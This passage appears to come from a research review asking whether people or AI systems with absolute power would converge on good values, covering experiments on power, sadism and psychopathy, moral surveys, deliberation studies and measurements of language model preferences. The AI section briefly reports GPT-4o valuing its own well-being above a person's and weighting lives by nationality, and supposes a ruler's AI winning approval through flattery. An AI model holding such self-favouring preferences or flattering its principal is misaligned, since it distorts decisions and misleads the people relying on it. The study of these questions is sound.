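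But the payoffs could also explain this behavior. When a selfish leader has one follower, that follower loses 60 points. With three followers, the leader gains the same amount but each follower loses only 20, which may feel less bad. The "very selfish" option also triples his gain. So a leader might take more even if his conscience hadn't changed, and the result doesn't show that power damages someone's character. It still isn't reassuring about rulers, who can spread the cost of a palace over millions of people.

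These leaders could get more money only by taking it from their followers, so the experiment is better evidence about people like Leopold II than about a ruler whose AI can make anything she wants.

### Whether power brings out the person

Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire took less at the beginning, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as strongly as those with low testosterone. In a follow-up, Mead et al. (2018) tested whether power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic, and linked the effect to feelings of entitlement and a readiness to exploit others.

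As one possible explanation for the testosterone result, Bendahan's team suggested that testosterone makes people worse at reading other people's feelings, citing a small experiment on women. But Nadler and colleagues (2019), in *Does Testosterone Impair Men's Cognitive Empathy?*, gave 643 men either testosterone or a placebo in two trials and found no such effect. Testosterone might still matter for some other reason.

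Other research suggests that power makes some people less selfish. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment on moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's idea of who they are. When they felt powerful, people with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly, and people with a weak one acted more selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make the first group more alert to the moral side of a decision and the second group less alert.

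This fits a view that Sturm and Antonakis discuss in their review, *Interpersonal Power* (2013). On this view, power frees people to express themselves, so its effects may depend on what they were like before. Herd similarly claims that secure power "purifies" a ruler. On either view, much depends on whether the ruler cared about being good before she took power.

However, someone with a strong moral identity can still have poor moral judgement. The inquisitor who burns heretics presumably cares a great deal about being moral, and he might refuse to take any money from his followers. *Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace* (2015) proposes that power makes people more certain about what is right and wrong, which leads them to punish wrongdoers more severely. Experiments that measure selfishness would not detect this danger.

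It isn't clear why honesty failed to protect leaders in one experiment when moral identity did in another. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, and feeling powerful is different from controlling someone's pay. Many experiments in this field ask people to imagine having power, or to remember a time when they had it, instead of giving them any. Participants may then act as they think the experimenter expects. Bendahan and colleagues criticise earlier work for this, and for using small or imaginary stakes. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) again used real payments and found that leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning.

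Fraud has also affected this field. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a set of forum notes, tells readers to check any paper connected with Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented data. Stapel co-authored one such paper, Lammers and colleagues (2010), which reported that powerful people condemned other people's cheating more but behaved less morally themselves. Lammers says the committee investigating the fraud cleared the paper.

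### People who pay to do harm

Everyone in these experiments gained something by being selfish, so the experiments are better evidence about indifferent people like Bram than about cruel people like Cass. To find people like Cass, researchers have to give participants a chance to harm someone and gain nothing else from it.

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, asked 71 people to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: dropping live bugs into a grinder, helping someone else do it, cleaning dirty toilets or putting a hand in ice water. The bugs had names, such as Muffin, and a hidden barrier kept them safe. Just over half chose to kill bugs or to help. Those who chose to kill had the highest scores on a questionnaire about enjoying cruelty. Among people with high scores, those who chose to kill reported more pleasure than those who chose another job.

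Their second experiment let people blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. Participants with various unpleasant traits, including psychopathy and narcissism, did so when it was easy. But only the sadistic ones turned up the volume after realising that the opponent wouldn't fight back, and only they were willing to do a boring task first to earn the chance. This is worrying because a ruler with secure power faces nobody who can fight back, though blasting someone with noise is much less cruel than torturing them.

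*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester et al., 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 people. Sadistic participants enjoyed hurting someone while they were doing it, provided they thought the victim was suffering. This suggests that an AI couldn't satisfy Cass with puppets unless it hid from her that they felt nothing. The sadistic participants also felt worse afterwards. It would be useful for a truthful AI to tell Cass this, since she may believe that dominating people makes her happy, but she could respond by asking the AI to remove the bad feeling and leave the pleasure.

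Economists have looked for harmful motives with money-burning games, in which players can destroy each other's earnings. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald gave some players unfair advantages and let everyone pay to destroy others' money. Nearly two-thirds did. They mostly targeted richer players, so many may have been punishing what they considered undeserved luck.

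In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009), two players each had some money and could destroy part of the other's, which brought no profit. When the victim couldn't retaliate, players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions. Some may have been bored or curious rather than sadistic, since they had little else to do, and losing part of a windfall doesn't hurt a stranger much. But the result shows that plenty of ordinary people will do a little pointless harm when it is safe.

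### How common psychopathy is

Psychopaths feel little empathy or remorse, but they don't necessarily enjoy other people's pain. A psychopathic ruler might be completely indifferent to her subjects. Even so, people often use estimates of how many psychopaths there are to estimate how many people would make terrible rulers.

Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined studies of 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults have psychopathy. When they counted only studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the estimate was 1.2 per cent.

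The PCL-R is the standard clinical instrument for psychopathy. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores them on twenty items, for a maximum of 40 points. The usual cut-off is 30 in North America and often 25 in Europe. Many other studies ask people to describe themselves on a questionnaire, and the researchers have to choose a cut-off.

Psychopathic traits vary by degree, so the number of people who count as psychopaths depends heavily on the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off two standard deviations above the average includes 2.3 per cent of people. Lowering it to one and a half almost triples that share, to 6.7 per cent.

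The instruments also measure somewhat different things. Several PCL-R items concern crime and delinquency, so a ruthless politician with a clean record would score lower than an equally ruthless burglar. The lower estimate could therefore miss some of the people most likely to gain power.

### From one per cent to ten

One participant in the forum debate about rulers guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when under no pressure. He thought such people were more common among the powerful, and put the chance that an all-powerful ruler would be one at about 10 per cent. He also mentioned a rough estimate that 10 per cent of people are psychopaths, but doubted that anyone has no empathy at all.

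The 1 per cent is an estimate of how many people have more sadism than empathy. It is close to the PCL-R figure, but psychopathy tests don't measure this, and neither do the sadism experiments. A questionnaire on each trait would not be enough, because the scores would be on different scales, so a person who scored 20 for empathy and 15 for sadism wouldn't necessarily have more empathy. Researchers could put the two on one scale by finding out how much someone would pay to give a stranger $10, and how much to destroy $10 of the stranger's money. They would still be measuring people under ordinary pressures.

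*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) provides some evidence about the rise from 1 to 10 per cent. It combined 92 samples to study psychopathic traits and leadership. People with more of these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders, with a correlation of about 0.07, and were slightly less effective as leaders.

A rough calculation shows what so weak a correlation could do under very strong selection. Suppose that psychopathic traits and the ability to gain power both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.07. The one person in a million who is best at gaining power is, on average, about 4.95 standard deviations above the mean in that ability. Such people would then be about

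0.07 × 4.95 ≈ 0.35

standard deviations above the mean in psychopathic traits. If a cut-off labels 1 per cent of the whole population psychopaths, it labels about 2.4 per cent of this group. For the figure to reach 10 per cent, the correlation would have to be about 0.22, three times what the meta-analysis found.

The data support the direction of the forum guess but not its size, though the size could still be right. Most leadership research is about people in ordinary organisations, and the chance to seize control of a superintelligence might attract a much worse group, as Davidson expects. A correlation measured among ordinary people may also not hold at such extremes. The calculation uses psychopathy rather than sadism because nobody has comparable data on how sadism affects a person's chances of gaining power.

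The "under no pressure" part of the guess has the least evidence behind it. The leaders in the Swiss experiment were students who earned $59 on average and knew that researchers were recording their choices, though anonymously. Afterwards they still had exams to take and rent to pay. No experiment has made anyone permanently safe and rich, let alone followed them for decades, so none can test whether security improves people as Herd expects. Nor has anyone tested how people treat others once they no longer need anything from them.

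In another forum exchange, a more pessimistic participant cited published studies to estimate that roughly 4 per cent of people are sadistic and 6 per cent narcissistic. But most of his pessimism came from guesses about the effects of absolute power. He thought it would corrupt more than half of all people, including those who were already sadistic, narcissistic, psychopathic or spiteful. He also thought more than half of the rest would do astronomical damage despite good intentions, which leaves fewer than one person in four who could safely rule. He calculated that the optimist he was arguing with would have trusted about nine in ten.

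## Surveys and deliberation experiments on agreement about values

Even if nine people in ten would use absolute power kindly, two of them might still want very different worlds. Premise 3 of the optimistic argument holds that knowledge and reflection would bring their values closer together. Nobody can test this directly, because that would take centuries and teaching by a superintelligence. But researchers have measured how much people agree now, whether countries' values are becoming more alike, and how a few days of good information and discussion affect people's opinions.

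### What nearly everyone approves of

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for moral rules that all societies share. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they expected people everywhere to approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They searched anthropologists' reports on 60 societies around the world and found 962 cases in which people morally judged one of the seven. People approved in 961 of them.

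| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (out of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 |

The low numbers mostly reflect gaps in the reports, and the researchers also defined fairness narrowly. The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. The near-unanimity is a little less striking than it looks, because even a passing mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Still, no society in the sample generally condemned any of the seven behaviors.

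These rules would restrain a ruler less than one might hope. Helping one's group includes going to war for it and favouring its members over outsiders, and returning injuries means taking revenge. Societies also differed over who could own what, and some allowed slavery, so a slave owner and an abolitionist can both believe in respecting property. People everywhere also approve of respecting superiors, which would suit a tyrant.

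In *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry told Quartz that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". But Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how strongly people held each rule, or what people did when two rules conflicted. They had the impression that some societies put family before the group while others did the opposite, and that revenge was an overwhelming duty in some places but gave way to group harmony in others. Their theory predicts such differences, because people who face different problems of cooperation should rank the rules differently.

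If that is right, the prime minister's ranking might change too, since she hardly needs anyone's cooperation once her AI can do everything. But the psychologist Paul Bloom argues in a published comment on the study that morality includes more than cooperation, such as the feeling that it is wrong to walk up to someone and punch them in the face. If such feelings never depended on needing other people, she could keep them after that need disappears.

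People may also share a moral rule but apply it mainly within their own society. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, read stories about seven harmful acts, including theft, rape and wife-beating, to 237 adults in California, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies. On average, 95 per cent of participants rated an act as bad or extremely bad. The researchers then asked them to imagine that a local authority had said the act was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

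In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly when they were distant in time or place. In four societies, people also judged them less harshly when the authority approved, and the other three leaned the same way. The questions about time, place and approval always came in the same order, which may have influenced the answers, and people who judged an act less bad didn't necessarily find it acceptable. Both effects could still matter for a ruler, because most of her subjects live far from her and she is the authority who declares which acts aren't bad.

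### The same principles with different weights

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the player decides who dies. More than two million people made about 40 million decisions. Worldwide, they strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Among the players who described themselves, men and women, rich and poor, and people on the left and right favored the same side of each choice.

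But the strength of the preferences varied between countries, which fell into three broad clusters. In the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, players cared much less about saving the young. In the "Southern" cluster, mainly Latin America and places with French influence, players had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women over men. Players in countries with more economic inequality were more willing to save high-status people over low-status people. The players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries exactly.

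Two players who both believe in saving more lives and in saving the young can still make opposite decisions if they weight those values differently. Suppose the car can save either one child or two pensioners, and both players count each life as 1 and add a bonus for a child. If the first player's bonus is 0.5, the child scores 1.5 and the pensioners score 2, so the first player saves the pensioners. The second player's bonus is 1.5, which raises the child's score to 2.5, so that player saves the child. An AI that distributed a country's medicines using one player's weights would let different people die than if it used the other's.

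Broad agreement in a quick game also doesn't show what people would think on reflection. In 2017, a German ethics commission stated that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age. This contradicts one of the three strongest preferences in the experiment, so either the commission or most of the players would have to change their minds for the two to agree.

### Whether countries are growing more alike

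The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Interviewers asked 40 questions about values in each of the first seven rounds, and 76 countries took part at least twice. Between 1981 and 2022, countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, and they diverged most over personal freedom. The spread in national opinion about whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141 per cent, and the spread on euthanasia grew by 61 per cent.

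Australians and Pakistanis have diverged on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. When the survey was first run in each country, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis said it was. The latest figures are 18 per cent for Australians and 49 per cent for Pakistanis.

Getting richer didn't make countries agree either. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. This is only mild evidence against Herd's view that safety and wealth improve people, since both places became more tolerant, as he would probably hope.

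A growing gap can also be a stage on the way to agreement. Suppose acceptance of some new idea spreads through a country along an S-shaped curve, so that after *t* years the share of people who accept it is

1/(1 + e<sup>(30 − *t*)/10</sup>).

A second country follows the same curve 30 years later. At the start, 5 per cent of people in the first country accept the idea and almost nobody in the second does. After 45 years the figures are 82 and 18 per cent, and after 90 years they are nearly 100 and 95. A survey that covered only the first 45 years would find the two countries diverging sharply, even though nearly everyone in both eventually accepts the idea.

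The real data fit this story only partly. The divergence slowed in the later rounds, as it would if other countries were beginning to catch up. But on the seven questions where countries diverged most, average opinion in Asia and Africa hardly changed, and Pakistan moved away from Australia on obedience. Neighbouring countries have also grown more alike while the world as a whole has grown apart, which could mean people are picking up values from those around them. We can't tell from forty years of surveys whether the slower countries are following the same path later or moving toward different values.

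### Huemer's argument from history

The philosopher Michael Huemer looks at a much longer period. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he uses history to defend moral realism, roughly as follows:

1. Over the centuries, people's values have become more liberal.
2. Sceptics say that moral beliefs come from emotions that genes and culture instil, and that these have nothing to do with moral truth.
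3. Such influences don't explain why values keep moving in the same direction on so many issues.
4. The movement would make sense if liberalism were objectively correct and people were gradually finding this out.

In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Huemer's evidence, which includes changing attitudes to slavery, torture, execution, war, colonisation and votes for women. Huemer says the trend has lasted for millennia, has sped up in the last two centuries and affects virtually every country.

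This needn't conflict with the surveys. Australians and Pakistanis can grow further apart in their views on divorce and children's obedience while both countries ban slavery. Huemer's examples mostly concern violence and oppression, which fits the weakest kind of convergence, where nobody is massacred, enslaved or tortured. The prime minister's subjects would have reason to be encouraged if they could rely on her for that much, even if she also had firm views about their marriages.

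Philosophers disagree about why values changed. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that there seems to have been a global shift towards liberal values but argues that anti-realists can explain it better than Huemer's realist account does. Nathan Cofnas, another critic of Huemer, attributes the shift to self-interest, which can change people's values whether or not the new ones are true. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, replies that Cofnas's explanation is incomplete.

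If Cofnas is right, the history gives little reassurance about the prime minister, because her interests no longer depend on anyone's consent. On Huemer's view, she could in principle discover that liberalism is correct, but she would still have to care enough to act on it.

Agreement among countries on liberal values is also more persuasive if they reached those values separately. If ten laboratories get the same result but nine copied the first, their agreement isn't persuasive. Curry and his colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem, but modern countries trade with, conquer and imitate one another, so they provide fewer independent cases than there are countries.

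### A weekend in Dallas

Experiments can separate the effects of discussion from those of conquest and fashion. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on "America in One Room", an event that brought a random sample of 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Before and after deliberating, the voters rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They read arguments that experts on both sides had checked, talked in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of experts. A control group of 844 people who did not attend answered essentially the same questions both times.

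Republicans and Democrats had started very far apart on 26 of the proposals. On each, at least 15 per cent of Republicans chose one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Democrats chose the other, and most of the others who took a side were on the same side as their party's extreme. After the weekend, the parties were closer on 22 of the 26, and the change was statistically significant on 19, according to Stanford News (2021). *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, the researchers' later account in Persuasion, says that all 26 became less polarised.

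Part of the difference may come from the definition of polarisation. Fishkin and colleagues count a proposal as less polarised if both parties end up on the same side of it, even if they are further apart than before. Suppose Republicans move from 4 to 5.5 and Democrats from 6 to 8. The gap grows from 2 to 2.5, but both parties now favour the proposal. This definition makes sense for deciding whether to go ahead with a proposal, since an AI serving either party would now do so.

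The counts don't show how far people moved, though Fishkin and colleagues call the changes large. They also report that in similar earlier events, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News that participants began to see one another as human beings. Their attitudes shifted as they learned how a policy would affect the others personally.

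This casts doubt on the idea that a ruler will improve because her AI tells her the truth. Accurate reports may not change her much if she reads them alone. She might improve more if her AI also introduced her to the people in them, just as people in laboratory dictator games gave more when they could see who would get the money. But the voters in Dallas met as equals, and a farmer might not tell an all-powerful prime minister what he thinks of her farm policy.

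The participants also discussed policies, and people can come to agree about a policy without changing their terminal values. Two voters may both want poor families to earn more but disagree about the minimum wage because one expects it to destroy jobs. To find out whether values had changed, researchers would need to ask questions such as "If a higher minimum wage destroyed no jobs, would you support it?" Someone who still said no might object to the government setting wages at all.

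The weekend in Dallas may have changed some of the participants' terminal values, since they also came to feel much warmer towards the other party. But liking people more is only a small part of agreeing with them about what is good, and the participants did not have to decide whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer or how many people there should be.

It is also unclear how long the effects lasted. The researchers wrote in Persuasion that participants voted overwhelmingly in line with their new policy preferences in the 2020 election. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) says that attitudes moderated in the short run but people ultimately returned to their old views. Both could be true, because a vote is one choice between a few candidates and may stay the same after many of the opinions behind it have faded. If the effects do fade, the prime minister would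 need repeated weekends like this one.

### Agreement with an AI's help

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to mediate within small groups of people in the UK. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communication inspired it. The groups discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and childcare. Each person wrote an opinion, the AI drafted a statement for the whole group, the participants criticised it, and the AI revised it.

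The experiments' 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, modestly above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that discussions with the AI reduced disagreement within groups, while discussions without a mediator did not. The result was the same in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's population.

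So an AI can already help strangers agree about politics, which offers some hope that a better one could help them agree about values. But people in a group can grow closer without the population converging. Suppose a thousand people are split evenly on some question and talk in groups of five, and in each group the minority adopts the majority's view. Every group is now unanimous, but about half the groups say yes and half say no, so the population is about as divided as before. Similarly, two rulers with different advisers could each come to agree with their own advisers and still disagree just as much with each other.

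This suggests a way to distinguish conformity from better reasoning. If people are merely conforming, where a group ends up should depend on who was in it. If they are reasoning better, groups that start with different majorities should end up with similar answers. (They might also do so if the mediator itself pushed every group towards the same answer.)

The weekend in Dallas raises the same question. Each group contained members of both parties, so the parties' averages would have moved closer together if people had just drifted towards the middle of their own group, without learning anything. The organisers asked for confidential answers and didn't ask the groups to agree, which should have reduced the pressure to conform. But people can also sincerely adopt an opinion because they like the person who holds it.

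Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that the group would approve of, which creates a further problem. People may approve of a statement because it is wise, or because it is vague enough to suit everyone, such as "immigration policy should be fair." Participants found the AI's statements clearer than the human ones, so vagueness probably doesn't fully explain their approval. They also thought the AI presented the majority's position better, but their ratings of how well it included the minority's position did not differ significantly from those for the human statements. An AI trained in the same way to please a ruler would need only that person's approval, and might win it through flattery.

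Few researchers have tested how well language models do this work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but urges designers to use AI in ways that strengthen the human relationships involved. Diamond's explanation of the Dallas results gives this advice some support. If people come to care about others by meeting them, a ruler who leaves all the meetings to an AI may get a well-worded compromise without caring about the others any more than before.

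### Experts who go on disagreeing

A weekend is far shorter than the centuries Herd has in mind, but philosophers spend whole careers thinking about what is right and still disagree. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a forum essay defending moral realism, says most philosophers are realists but the view is far from universal. Huemer, Hopster, Cofnas and Arvan all know the history of slavery and torture, yet they disagree about what it shows. In his comment on Curry's study, Bloom lists rival theories that base morality on anywhere from one to six foundations, and says nobody yet knows which of them, if any, is correct.

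Some of this disagreement would make little difference to how anyone governs. A realist and an anti-realist may vote for the same party and be equally horrified by torture. Philosophers also have a professional reason to disagree, since they are unlikely to become well known by agreeing with their colleagues. But many of them have read the same books and studied at similar universities, so they may agree more than equally thoughtful people from different cultures would.

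Training may not protect philosophers from path dependence either. Researchers can test this by giving philosophers the same moral cases in different orders and seeing whether their verdicts change. If the verdicts do change, even agreement among philosophers would be less impressive if they had all learned the subject in the same order.

Lasting disagreement among experts is strong evidence against easy convergence, but very little evidence against eventual agreement. To illustrate this, we give three possibilities equal starting probabilities and guess how likely experts would be to still disagree if each were true. The last column shows each starting probability multiplied by that likelihood, then divided by the sum of these products.

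| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance that experts would still disagree | Probability given that they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One career of careful thought is enough | 33% | 5% | 3% |
| People would agree, but only after far longer | 33% | 80% | 44% |
| People would never agree | 33% | 95% | 53% |

The guesses could be wrong, but any similar guesses would give the same pattern. The first possibility becomes very unlikely, while the relative odds of the other two barely change, because we would expect today's experts to disagree in either case.

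Slow convergence would be a much bigger problem under Herd's ruler, who has to do her own reflecting, than under Habryka's.

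## Whether AI systems choose alike whoever trains or instructs them

Researchers can put the same thousands of questions to AI systems that rival companies in several countries have already trained. They can't run a similar test on two rulers, because nobody can watch them reflect for centuries to see whether they end up agreeing. If AI systems choose alike whoever built them, the prime minister and the rival she defeated might govern similarly just because they would own similar systems.

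The systems in these studies are language models. In pre-training, a company trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. It then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. A model could pick up values at either stage.

### Working out what a model prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as someone receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

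They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their method, the score of each outcome *x* varies around an average *μ*<sub>x</sub> with variance *σ*<sub>x</sub>². The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>)/√(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. Suppose the parrot has an average score of 1, some other outcome has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the parrot Φ(1), or about 84 per cent, of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the model's actual choices as closely as possible.

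No set of scores fits well if a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Such circular preferences were rarer in larger models, and in the largest they appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested. The scores also partly predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

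Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of models by calculating the cosine similarity of their lists of scores. This is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and −1 when they are exactly opposed. More capable models had more similar lists, even when they came from different families.

Two AIs can score outcomes almost identically and still govern differently. Suppose two models score a hundred outcomes as either 1 or −1 and disagree about only one. Their cosine similarity is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, even if the outcome they disagree about is cancelling elections. They make the same choice only if both rank the same option first, and a high average similarity doesn't guarantee that.

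The models also converged on some values that aren't admirable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, larger models tended to give low scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Premise 3 of the optimistic argument requires both agreement and good values, and these measurements are much better evidence of agreement than of good values.

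### When the form of the question changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubted that the figures about human lives meant much. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. When it had to lean one way, it again favoured some countries over others. When it could also answer "no preference", it did so for every pair.

They found similar instability when they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These trivial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, models compared cover letters written in different cultural styles. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating could change its preferences considerably.

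This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say exactly what a model values. Its effect on the finding about GPT-4o is less clear. A model with no preference should split its forced choices evenly across both orderings of the options, so a consistent lean towards some countries still needs explaining. An AI that runs a health service will also face forced choices, such as which of two patients gets the only dose of a medicine. A model that has learned to say "no preference" in a questionnaire might choose between the patients by lot, but neither experiment had a model actually allocate medicine.

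Khan and colleagues didn't test whether models become more alike as they get larger. If changing the format shifted each model's answers at random, the models would look less similar than they are. But a shared habit, such as picking the answer that sounds most responsible, would make them look more similar than they would be in government.

### Agreement on everyday problems

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used more ordinary questions. They collected 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, study, relationships and ethics. Two models wrote possible actions for each request, with each action expressing one of ten basic values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, then answered multiple-choice questions with four of these actions as options.

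Huang and colleagues calculated how often each model chose each of ten values. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of models. The researchers also gave a sample of the questions to Americans, and the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions, while each person answered about 110. If someone picks a value 10 per cent of the time, chance alone will typically move their measured share by

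√(0.1 × 0.9/110) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 for a model. Some of the variation between people is therefore just noise.

A profile also doesn't show how a model answered each question. Two models could each choose security in half the questions that offered it, and so get the same security score, without ever choosing it on the same question.

The average profile of the 47 people whose answers Huang and colleagues kept was also very close to the models' average, with a correlation of 0.99, which might suggest that the models have settled on what a typical person wants. However, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts World Values Survey participants into types and finds that most leading models come closest to a type that includes only 10.5 per cent of participants. Both findings could be true, because Huang and colleagues found that models rank values in much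 the same order as people do but score them more strongly.

The same experiment also shows what happens when somebody tells a model which value to act on. Huang and colleagues asked four models to answer as a person who strongly held a particular value. The models could already identify the action that matched a given value 88.7 per cent of the time. They did slightly worse when playing the person, and the largest average drop, Gemini's, was 3.9 per cent. Huang and colleagues were interested in why performance fell at all, but the small size of the drop matters more to someone living under a ruler, because it means that models that chose almost identically by default could act on ten different values when told to.

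This doesn't show that models will follow a cruel ruler, because choosing the cautious answer about a mortgage is very different from arresting the opposition. It is also hard to give a model someone's whole outlook through an instruction. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer surveys as people from a particular country would, the results were erratic, and the answers of people from other countries were closer to that country's opinions than the models' answers were. The prime minister's AI may be able to carry out a list of her priorities long before it can predict her view on something she didn't list.

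### Differences between developers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, rather than asking the models for opinions. They then showed each model its own description and asked how favourable the writer seemed to be. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and to Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model also gave different assessments when it wrote in Arabic or Russian instead of English.

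Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality and the environment, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and strong central authority. These differences may not reflect the companies' politics, because models from Anthropic and OpenAI were similar to Grok, and few people would expect those three companies to share a worldview. Buyl and colleagues didn't have enough information about how the models were made to identify the causes. So there is good evidence that it matters who makes a model, but this doesn't show that makers can give their models the values they want.

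In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that Claude, Anthropic's model, had expressed in real conversations. They picked pairs of values at random and had models write requests in which serving one value would mean neglecting the other. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph for the board promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

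Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Each answer was then scored from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Claude models tended to put more weight on ethical responsibility, OpenAI models on efficiency and Gemini models on emotional depth.

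The researchers designed the scenarios to cause disagreement, so the numbers don't measure how often models disagree in normal use. A Claude model did the scoring, and some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about the praise for Claude's sense of responsibility. But any bias toward Claude would not easily explain why models from the same company disagreed with each other. OpenAI trains its models to follow a published specification of how they should behave, and five of them still disagreed sharply in about 26,000 scenarios.

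These results are compatible with the near-perfect correlations that Huang and colleagues found. Models can favour the same values on average and still weigh them differently when those values conflict, much as human societies share a few moral rules but rank them differently. Governments spend much of their time dealing with such conflicts.

### Letting models argue

All these studies measured models' immediate choices, whereas premise 3 is about what people would think after reflection. Models can argue with one another far faster than people can, and several groups had them do so in 2026.

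In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models debated ethical dilemmas, each representing a different interested party. When they had a fixed list of actions and three rounds of argument, only 6 per cent of debates ended in full agreement. In a different design, the models received a proposal that combined their positions. None rejected it outright, but each wanted a different change. Once a single proposal included these changes and the models could only accept or reject it, 95.1 per cent of the votes were unanimous.

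This may be a good way to write a treaty, but the agreement came mostly from the procedure, and no model had to change its values. The prime minister doesn't need to compromise with anyone, so a method that produces acceptable compromises gives her subjects little evidence of what she will do.

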